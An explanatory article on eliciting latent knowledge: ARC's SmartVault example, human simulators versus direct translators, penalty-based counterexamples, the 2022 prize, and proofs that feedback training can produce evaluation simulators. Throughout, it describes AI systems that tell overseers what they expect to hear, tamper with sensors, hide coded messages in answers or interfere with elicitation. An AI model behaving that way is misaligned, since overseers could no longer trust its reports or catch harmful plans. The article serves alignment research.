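# Human simulators: do methods for eliciting a model's knowledge find the truth or what people would say?

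## What a human simulator is and why training may find one

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about things that its human overseers cannot check. The name comes from a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The obvious way to get such reports is to train the model on questions whose answers people already know. But a model can do equally well on those questions by answering with what it takes to be true or with what a person would believe on seeing the available evidence. A model that does the latter is called a human simulator, and much of the research on ELK is about which of the two kinds of model a given training method produces.

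### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room) combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them while the owner watches through a camera.

The core of the system is a predictor, a learned model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well. The people judging don't have to understand the actions, because they only need to recognise a safe diamond on a screen.

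But some plans will swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and their predicted videos look just as good as the videos of plans that protect it. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may get past any set of sensors, and partly because they think it is unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from your own security system. Sending a guard to inspect the vault and write a report amounts to adding another sensor. In their worst case, the AI incapacitates him and writes the report itself.

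Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information. If a thief puts a screen in front of the lens and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond, it must somehow have taken the screen into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal processing of the scene to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner with a reliable reporter could reject any plan that got a "no" without learning how the theft worked.

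The reporter is hard to train because human labellers would often be wrong about the complicated plans. The natural first try is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that the plans are simple and any tampering is obvious, and to train the reporter on people's answers about those scenes. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

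### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The two nets describe the world with different variables. The human's has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. They concede that real models are messier, but see no reason why that would make honesty easier to obtain.

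A direct translator is a reporter that works from the predictor's own variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond, looks up which of the human's categories that location falls under, and answers accordingly, so its answer is what the human ought to believe. A human simulator takes only the video so far, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It reasons from these as the human would and answers with what the human would conclude.

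The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for proposed solutions, compares the simulator and the translator in two worlds with identical camera footage. In the first world the diamond is safe, and in the second a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second. The simulator answers "yes" in both, because everything it bases its answer on is the same in both.

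Suppose, as an invented example, that people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the vault without a mistake, and that the predictor gets every scene right. Both reporters then match all 1,000 labels. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the answers are from the labels, and here the loss is the same for both reporters.

Now let the people get 30 of the 1,000 wrong, and in a regular way: under bright light, say, they always take a glass replica for the diamond. The simulator is a model of these people, glare and all, so it reproduces the 30 wrong labels and still scores 1,000. The translator answers those 30 questions correctly and loses a mark for each. (The regularity matters. If the 30 mistakes were random slips, no model of the people could anticipate them.)

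Then the vault's AI starts carrying out its own plans, and the owner asks 1,000 new questions. People would answer 100 of them wrongly from the footage. The simulator gets those 100 wrong and the rest right, while the translator gets all 1,000 right. But an owner who graded the answers by watching the video would mark all of the simulator's answers right and 100 of the translator's wrong.

| Invented example | Human simulator | Direct translator |
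|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training questions, no human errors: mismatches with the labels | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 training questions, 30 human errors: mismatches with the labels | 0 | 30 |
| 1,000 deployment questions, footage fools people on 100: false answers | 100 | 0 |
| The same deployment questions: answers people would mark wrong | 0 | 100 |

Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic labelling error favours the simulator, but they mostly set errors aside because they see several promising ways to reduce them. The tie in the first row of the table, by contrast, would remain even with perfect data. They also expect that a training method that favoured the translator would tolerate a little bad data. For example, if 10,000 labelled questions were enough to teach the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. The 3 per cent error rate in the invented example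 is 300 times that, so this tolerance may be small compared with real error rates.

### What breaks the tie

When two solutions fit the data equally well, which one training finds depends on the learning procedure's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to reach some solutions before others. There is a decent case that this bias favours the translator, because the predictor has already had to understand the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. In an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected something like this, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical.

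Training may find a simulator because a capable model whose main task involves predicting people already contains machinery for working out what they will say. The reporter can reuse that machinery, whereas translation might need new machinery. The 2021 report gives this argument less weight than the post did, because a reporter could also learn a model of people on its own, and that might still be simpler than translating from a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours.

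None of this shows that training does find the simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could tell a coherent story of failure, however unlikely. By that standard they ruled out several schemes for better data and several penalties on bad reporters. Neural networks learn by a step-by-step adjustment called gradient descent, and for the basic strategy Christiano and colleagues thought it "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

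Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem more precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a weather-reporting AI that learns from records of temperature, rainfall and wind. No instrument records sunshine, so the training feedback can never depend on it directly, though the model may be able to infer it. They consider it natural for such a model to generalise to giving answers that humans would evaluate as true, and they prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest model. They also point out that the same gap can arise when humans see all the data but can't interpret it. For example, a drone can use its laser-scanner readings to judge the shape and distance of nearby objects while streaming the same readings to an operator who can't make sense of them.

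### How it differs from lying and from ignorance

A human simulator answers each question by working out what a person would conclude, which gives the truth on most questions. If it says a stolen diamond is still in place, it need not want to deceive the owner, though a model that does could give the same answer. Christiano's post draws a similar distinction. It uses the term "instrumental policy" for the unwanted behaviour of answering well only because good answers earn a low loss. He often has in mind models that pursue a low loss as an end in itself, with no further plan to gain influence.

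The harm does not depend on the model's intent, either. If the owner uses the reporter to screen plans, a simulator passes every plan whose tampering would fool a human, so the search for good-looking plans can settle on one of those. A scheming model would add a separate difficulty, because it might interfere with the methods meant to read its knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions this possibility but does not test it.

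A wrong answer can also come from ignorance. If the predictor does not know about the theft, even the direct translator will say that the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only when the model knows better. The model must understand the question, the answer must be plainly false, and there must be good reason to think the model knows it is false. Their best sign of such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying the event. They deliberately limit the problem to clear cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it. They do not ask a reporter to settle whether a diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

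### Features, probes and salience

The reporter described so far is trained to give answers, but much of the experimental work looks inside the model instead. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that tracks some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French. A truth feature would track what the model itself takes to be true, while a simulator feature would track what some person or supervisor would say is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes the aim of ELK as finding activation patterns that point to the truth even when the model's output is false.

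The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input as true if the total is above some threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it an input lies. The original simulator could work through a human's whole chain of reasoning from the video, but a linear probe can only read off what the model has already computed. A probe can therefore end up as a human simulator only if the model already represents what people would say, or something that closely tracks it. We should expect models that learn from human text to represent this, but whether they do so in a form that a probe can pick up has to be measured.

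Christiano and colleagues anticipated that a researcher looking for the neuron that represents "there is a diamond" might instead find one that represents "the human thinks there is a diamond". They thought the researcher might be able to identify the wrong neuron by its relationships to other neurons. They were more worried about cases where familiar human concepts are complicated functions of the model's internals, so that no single neuron or direction represents them.

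Several features may fit the same data, and which one a method picks depends on salience, meaning how readily the method finds a feature because the model represents it strongly and simply. A method can therefore miss the property one wants even when the model can detect it perfectly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that uses no labels and looks for a set of judgements that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. One experiment used pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The method did no better than guessing. Any large language model can spot the word "sun", but nothing in its representation of a good poem favours mentioning the sun.

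The worry is that a method will pick the most salient feature that fits its data, and that this feature will be "what the supervisor would say". Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs first among their examples of features that may be more salient to a model than truth. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis directly. The closest one uses maths problems where a character in the prompt agrees with one of the answers.

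Fitting a truth probe to human labels on easy questions leads to the same tie as in the invented example, because a truth feature and a simulator feature sort the training questions identically. A coherence objective uses no outside labels and rewards answers for agreeing with one another. The best-known example, contrast-consistent search (CCS), poses each question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. But a person who accepts a claim will usually reject its denial, so a simulator feature can meet this objective about as well as a truth feature.

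An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the training objective, meant to favour one solution over others that fit the labels equally well. One example is a penalty on the reporter's computation time. Another is the confidence term used in some work on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. Canavan and colleagues note that such terms resemble the unsupervised objectives they studied, but they did not test confidence terms. A confidence term alone does not favour the translator over the human simulator, because people can be confidently wrong.

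Canavan and colleagues also warn that such a method can fail without anyone noticing. People use these methods when they don't have the correct answers, so they have nothing to check the results against. A vault owner who tested a simulator probe against the footage would find that they always agreed.

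## Arguments on paper: better data and penalties on the bad reporter

Correct labels on easy questions cannot separate the translator from the simulator. A designer can therefore change either the questions and labels or the rule by which training chooses between reporters with equal scores. Christiano and colleagues considered three strategies that change the data and five that change the rule, and thought of a way for each to fail. They ran no experiments, so the weight of their results depends on the rules they set for their arguments.

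### The builder and the breaker

They describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might go wrong, including how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data think. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder may object that the story contradicts itself, or that training would favour the honest reporter after all. The breaker has to find another story if the objection holds; otherwise the builder has to find another strategy.

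The breaker's world has to be coherent but does not have to be likely. The builder's honest system may use only a little more computation than the ordinary system would. Christiano and colleagues fear that if honesty took much more computation, someone would have a strong incentive to build the ordinary system anyway.

Most of their counterexamples use the two Bayes nets, the predictor's and the human's. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and the planned actions, calculates the probabilities of the values of all the other variables, and uses the result to predict the next video. Running a net forwards from causes to effects is easy, but inference, the step from evidence to hidden causes, can be very hard because it means searching for the best explanation of what one has seen. The translator can reuse what the predictor has inferred, while the simulator has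 to do fresh inference, and several of the penalties below are meant to exploit that difference.

### Labels from people who know more

One way to improve the labels is to get them from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer happens to think of three others, finds no trace of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. Training on the operator's label then penalizes a reporter that copies the observer, but not the translator.

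But the operator's plan uses only ideas that a human could have. A reporter can match the labels by reasoning with human concepts more thoroughly than any human does, checking all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues suppose that the reporter does the best it can and misses some of the operator's tricks. They argue that the predictor will have missed those tricks as well, so the translator also gets them wrong. The two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets an innocent-looking pattern of use corrupt the computer's memory. The bad reporter has no variable for that and reports that the diamond is safe. From here on, "human simulator" covers any reporter that reasons with the best human concepts available,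 not only one that copies a particular person.

If the gap lies in what humans don't know, AI assistants might help them learn it. Existing proposals for trustworthy assistants include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. The assistants would then speed up human science, and the operator would use the new knowledge to set up tricks that no one could understand unaided.

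Their counterexample is that science may need more resources than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which improves a network's predictions without anyone having to understand the changes, whereas science advances by steps that people do understand. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the vault is like that, the science people can do with the available resources will fall short of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best human understanding obtainable with those resources will fit every label but miss the attacks that can be understood only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

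This argument has less support than the others. The breaker simply answers "no" each time the builder asks whether people could have learned a particular fact, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. As stated, the argument also depends on the budget.

The third strategy, imitative generalization, tries to close the efficiency gap by using gradient descent to find knowledge in a form that people can use. A learned model predicts how humans would forecast the video if they adopted some change to their picture of the world. The search tries many changes and scores each on the quality of the resulting forecasts, minus a penalty if people find the change improbable. A person then adopts the highest-scoring change, uses the new picture to operate the vault, and labels the results.

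Here the breaker answers with ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a model of the world is made of, and the model that predicts best may contain no diamonds or robbers. It might also keep a variable's old name but change its meaning, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. People could use such a model to forecast what the camera will record, but not to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

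The easiest examples come from physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and an AI might think in terms of atoms or vibrating strings. An AI could also make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues were "by far most worried" about messier mismatches, where the AI's picture is neither a more detailed nor a coarser version of ours. They pointed to the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise only some of the internal structure.

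Christiano and colleagues thought people might be able to overcome a mismatch between an AI's model of the world and their own. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their code and the program that turns it into video, people who could watch the code run might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, even though discovering those rules might otherwise have taken tens of thousands of years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But Christiano and colleagues could not say how a person would recognise the right match for an arbitrary model. Without that, a search for a reporter can still return the simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

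Ontology identification is the special case of ELK in which finding this mapping is the whole problem. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether it made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest concerns predictors that run a learning process or pursue goals while they predict, so that some of the knowledge is in a model inside the model.

### Penalties that should favour the translator

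The other route leaves the labels alone and adds an auxiliary loss. Training then minimises

total loss = answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels, so the two reporters have the same answering loss and the one with the lower penalty wins. Real labels would ask more of the penalty. In the invented example where people got 30 of 1,000 labels wrong, the translator starts with an error rate of 0.03 against the simulator's zero, so λ times the difference in penalties has to come to more than 0.03.

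One natural way to favor the translator is to penalize complexity in the reporter. The simulator must contain a whole model of how humans think, including how their concepts relate, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Training a separate reporter for a single question could widen the gap, since the translator would then need only a few definitions while the simulator would still need the whole human model. But the definitions can get longer as the predictor grows, and the human model stays the same size, so the translator could end up more complex. For example, defining a person in the room takes more and more work as predictors go from modeling molecules to atoms to fields.

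Christiano and colleagues worked this out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules depending on their neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as a small shape that moves diagonally. To find an object in the grid, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice the storage. The simulator stores how objects behave, and the storage this takes grows more slowly with object size. With large enough objects, the simulator can be both simpler and faster than the translator.

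The second penalty is on computation time. The simulator has to reason through the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. This penalty may also fail if the predictor is huge. With ten trillion variables, checking many of them even briefly may take longer than a fixed amount of human-style reasoning. But the simulator has to do more inference on harder puzzles, while the translator reuses inference the predictor has already done, so the translator's advantage might last or even grow as models grow.

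The simulator is therefore faster than the translator only if the training questions are fairly easy to answer by human-style inference. Some inference problems are extremely hard, such as recovering the text behind an encrypted message, but the translator could not solve that one either. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the evidence but easy for a system that already knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset of such questions, and this counterexample left them more hopeful than any before it.

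### When belief is settled before truth

The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predicted video comes last, since the predictor has no reason to go on once it has one. It is suspicious if a reporter needs that final result, because a translator should be able to read the diamond's location from an earlier stage. So the penalty charges the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads, and also for its own. (Without the second charge, a reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.)

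Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the fake screen in front of the lens tears. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also determined whether the screen tears, because what a person would believe depends on that.

The breaker reverses the order of events. To illustrate with invented times, suppose the predictor works through a robbery minute by minute. In minute 2 the robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens. In minute 9 she takes the diamond if she is sure that nobody can ever find out, and otherwise leaves it. By the end of minute 2 it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it really is safe remains open until minute 9.

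A translator has to read on to minute 9. A reporter could instead stop as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter stops at minute 2 and says "yes". The shortcut never produces a wrong answer on the training questions, because the people there are always right, and it saves computation whenever the argument about belief turns up sooner. If that happens even occasionally in training, the reporter with the shortcut gets the lower total loss.

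After training, the reporter gives a false "yes" in exactly the cases where the owner needs it. This kind of tampering might not require a robber, because the vault's own search for plans could settle on it.

### Reporters that fit too many predictors, or contradict themselves

The fourth penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether variables 38 and 187 have the same value, so its answers would stop making sense if the predictor's variables were rearranged. A simulator needs only the variables that hold the video, so it would still give sensible answers with many different predictors.

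The logarithm comes from counting bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible predictors, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If the translator works with only 8 of them, then once we have the translator, specifying the predictor takes only 3 more bits. The translator saves 7 bits, which offset some of its length. If the simulator works with 512 predictors, it saves 1 bit.

A bad reporter can get the same saving by storing a description of the predictor. It quickly checks that the predictor matches, then simulates a human if it does and outputs nonsense if it doesn't, so it works with only one predictor. The description takes some space to store, but not much if the predictor is huge yet simple to describe, like a simulation in which enormous numbers of atoms all obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues noted a difficulty with this example of theirs, which is that a good predictor must also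 encode what sort of situation it is likely to start from. That includes everything it has learned about human psychology, which isn't simple to describe. They doubted that this would rescue the penalty but considered the question open.

The fifth penalty compares the reporter's answers across inputs. If two scenes are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, something is wrong. A subtler check uses statistics. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over ordinary plans, the vault stops him 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the time it tampers with the camera so that all looks well. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2 per cent of cases.

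Among plans that repeatedly access one spot in the computer's memory, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent, because it has learned that this access can corrupt the camera. People notice the access but see no significance in it, and still put the chance at 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe in about half of these plans. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of them and a successful defence in 1 per cent, with no connection between the two.

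The simulator has no information about the mechanism. It treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations for a safe-looking video, so it gives each a probability of about 25 per cent overall. But it gives almost no probability to both happening together, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. A person who doesn't understand the memory trick can still notice this odd pattern and penalise it.

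To beat this check, a bad reporter has to simulate a human and then adjust its answers to remove the patterns people would find odd. That takes extra work and requires information about the direction of the human model's errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the human's could expose those errors, and that running it many times would take very little compute compared with a predictor a trillion times the human's size. They also suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

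### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it got past every counterexample already on their list, so winning did not mean that a proposal worked.

One popular idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary, because in the two worlds with identical footage only the translator's answers differ. But a reporter can vary its answers without making them true. Suppose that people who see a safe-looking video would put the chance of hidden tampering at 5 per cent. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that starts off a random choice, and report tampering in about 5 per cent of such videos. Its answers then vary with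 the predictor's state but have no connection with whether tampering happened. If simulating a human takes much less computation than translating, it still takes less with a random choice added.

Other entrants tried to keep the reporter from modelling what people think. A simulator must contain something like a model of the human, so one can train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and penalise the reporter when the second network succeeds. The second network has to predict something other than people's answers to the training questions, such as how uncertain they say they are. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which does the same reasoning in a form that nobody can adapt to any other purpose. Cryptographers widely consider it possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that one can do nothing with it except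 run it. A much weaker scramble would defeat these proposals, because the penalty would not distinguish the scrambled simulator from a translator.

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI do something, such as guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are little help to an AI with limited computing power. But the reporter could instead help by hiding a code in its answers, for example in its choice of wording. Entrants blocked that by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. A reporter could still pass information through details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Builders can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but in any scene where tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle whether it happened. So the reporter could also use its answer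 to "did anyone tamper with the camera?" to carry the code.

Another idea was to train a series of increasingly strong predictors, each with its own reporter, and to keep the changes between successive reporters small. For a weak enough predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and staying honest as the predictors get stronger might take only small updates. The Alignment Research Center connected this with a common optimistic view in machine learning, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

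The counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of predicting while keeping the first. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking cells and later learn to track whole moving objects as well. The translator then needs a new dictionary, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest, depending on how the predictor stores each piece.

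Some entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with one another. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can only help if some of the reporters are already translators. It added that if training favours particular simulators, a rule that rewards agreement will help the simulators more.

### What a counterexample can and cannot settle

One coherent failure shows that a strategy does not work for every possible predictor. We can't infer from it how often training would produce such a failure, because the breaker's world counts in the game however unlikely it is.

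Several of these worlds are quite peculiar. The complexity penalty fails when the predictor is vastly larger than the human's model. The time penalty fails if the training questions are easy to answer by human-style inference, and the penalty on fitting many predictors fails if the predictor is simple to describe. The breaker would want one world with all of these features to defeat a strategy that combined the three penalties. A predictor that simulates physics atom by atom comes close, but Christiano and colleagues call their version of that example not particularly realistic. They thought the penalty on fitting many predictors had significant promise in what seemed to them the typical case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. A large neural network takes billions of numbers to describe, so a reporter that memorised it would be very complex.

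The arguments also compare the losses of finished reporters and assume that training ends up at the lower one. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. It might settle on a translator even though a simulator would score slightly better, or the reverse. So even in the world the breaker describes, a counterexample only shows that the training objective fails to favour honesty.

Christiano and colleagues held to the strict standard anyway, for three reasons. A method that works only while people can keep up with AI systems could break down soon after the systems overtake them, leaving little time to find another. Some of the dangers are hard to test on models too weak to show them. They could also try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. But they reported that many machine-learning researchers they had spoken to doubted that this kind of theory gets enough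 feedback from reality.

When they considered what they would do with a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they were much less strict. They would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. This approach needs only one reporter to be honest about any given problem. If a reporter that did well in training fails later, the most likely reason is that it tells people what they expect to hear, so even a single alarm deserves attention. That only works as long as nobody has trained a reporter to raise alarms or to be different for its own sake.

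### What ARC hoped for, and what it did next

Christiano and his co-writers on the 2021 report disagreed about the odds. He gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

They had first thought the main problem was finding any training objective that prefers the translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones. They found some encouragement even in the failures. The reporter that stops at minute 2 also looks for honest arguments that the diamond is safe, so it contains something like a translator along with its shortcut. If the two parts could be learned separately, the shortcut could be thrown away. They thought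 it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that better penalties would force the typical bad reporter into this form.

The idea that excited them most was to ask why a reporter's answers fit together. A translator's answers fit together because the predictor's internal structure matches the relations people expect. For example, the part of the network that represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes might be strongly connected to the part for eleven minutes. A simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a consistent story. If one could trace the reason, one could reward the translator's kind, but they admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is.

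The later work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is closest to this last idea. When ARC released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until one finds a reason to connect them, it called the problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview written by Jacob Hilton and published by ARC in October 2024, describes most of the 2021 strategies as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

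The work it describes instead looks for heuristic explanations of why a network behaves as it does, which are less strict than proofs. One use for them is mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center then considered its most promising approach to distinguishing between mechanisms that can produce the same behaviour. Normally, the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it makes the same forecast because of a rigged camera, a detector might pick up that the usual reason is missing, without a reporter having to describe it. This fits the original goal that Christiano and colleagues set for ELK, which was to distinguish the normal cause of a reassuring video from any other cause that would produce the same video.

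In 2024 the approach had large gaps. The method for scoring explanations was still informal. To work in the worst case, the approach needed every possible behaviour of a network to have an explanation, and a counterexample could block it. When researchers tried to estimate how often small language models would produce very rare outputs, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than simple sampling, but no better than searching directly for inputs that trigger those outputs. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of three posts by David Matolcsi from April and May 2025, covers problems with finding explanations, detecting mechanistic anomalies and estimating low probabilities.

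## Proofs: what feedback and consistency cannot settle

A proof can cover a whole class of methods if one accepts its assumptions, while a counterexample describes only one way a single method could fail. Researchers have proved that honest and simulated answers can get exactly the same score under two approaches to ELK. One approach trains a model on feedback about its answers, and the other searches the model's activations for a feature whose answers are logically consistent.

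### The weather reporter as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe ELK with a causal influence diagram. Like the Bayes nets that Christiano and colleagues used, it is a network of variables joined by arrows, but it also has variables for an agent's decisions and its reward in training. An arrow from one ordinary variable to another means that the first causally influences the second. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

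In the weather example, arrows run from sunshine to temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The agent sees these measurements and a question, then chooses an answer. If the question is about temperature, the agent gets a reward of 1 for giving the recorded figure and 0 for anything else. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of sunshine.

The diagram also lets one work out what happens when circumstances change. Say temperatures in the training reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, and the agent then gets reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4°C. One replaces the probabilities for temperature and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it gives the best possible answers, as measured by the reward, under every such change. If the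 wind gauge jammed and showed "no wind" every day while the developers checked the agent's answers against another station, a robustly capable agent would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

The diagram for a second example includes the person who gives the feedback. The agent reads a piece of code and predicts whether it is correct. An engineer also judges the code, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the engineer's verdict. When the code is simple, the engineer can tell whether it is correct, so an arrow runs from the code's correctness to the verdict. When somebody has written the code to hide a subtle fault, that arrow is missing, and the engineer has to guess from what is visible.

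### Truthful, honest, or agreeing with the evaluator

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it can see. An agent that puts the chance of sunshine at 60 per cent, rain at 20 per cent and fog at 20 per cent gives an honest answer if it says that the sun is shining. (Friedl and colleagues ask for a best guess and not for the probabilities, since today's language models mostly make plain assertions.)

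A speaker can be honest without being truthful. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes repeat their mistakes. When he does, he is honest but what he says is false. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He is also honest, but his answer is false because his model of the world is wrong.

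Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, because its best guess is always right. Even a less capable agent does best by giving its honest best guess if its reward depends on the truth. If developers could always reward true answers, they would be rewarding honesty too.

But the reward in the code example depends on the engineer's verdict. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely to be true. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a machine.

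### When the feedback contains predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 of the paper concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict it, so that its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reads some code with a timing fault and is 90 per cent sure the code is wrong. It has also learned that engineers tend to miss such faults, so it estimates an 80 per cent chance that this engineer will pass the code. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average and answering "wrong" earns 0.2, so the best policy is to say "correct" even though the agent believes the code is wrong.

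Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer spots every fault but writes down the opposite verdict one time in ten, the verdict is "wrong" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the honest answer still earns the most.

A robustly capable agent gives the answer with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is for matching the evaluator, the agent gives the evaluator's best guess wherever it differs from its own. The harder step is to show that the agent believes something other than what it says. Friedl and colleagues do this with an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that does well under enough changes of circumstances must have learned an accurate model of its environment. That theorem holds for almost all diagrams in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its reward.

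Theorem 5.1 therefore shows that every robustly capable agent is dishonest once the training feedback contains learnable mistakes. The theorem is about perfect agents, however. If the timing fault turns up in one training example out of 10,000, an honest agent loses 0.6 on that example, or 0.00006 per example on average, which may be too small a difference to affect a real training run. The proof also shows less about how an agent behaves in new situations if the agent is optimal only under training conditions. Such an agent might be honest in general and have learned the engineer's blind spot for timing faults as an exception.

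### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, if the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

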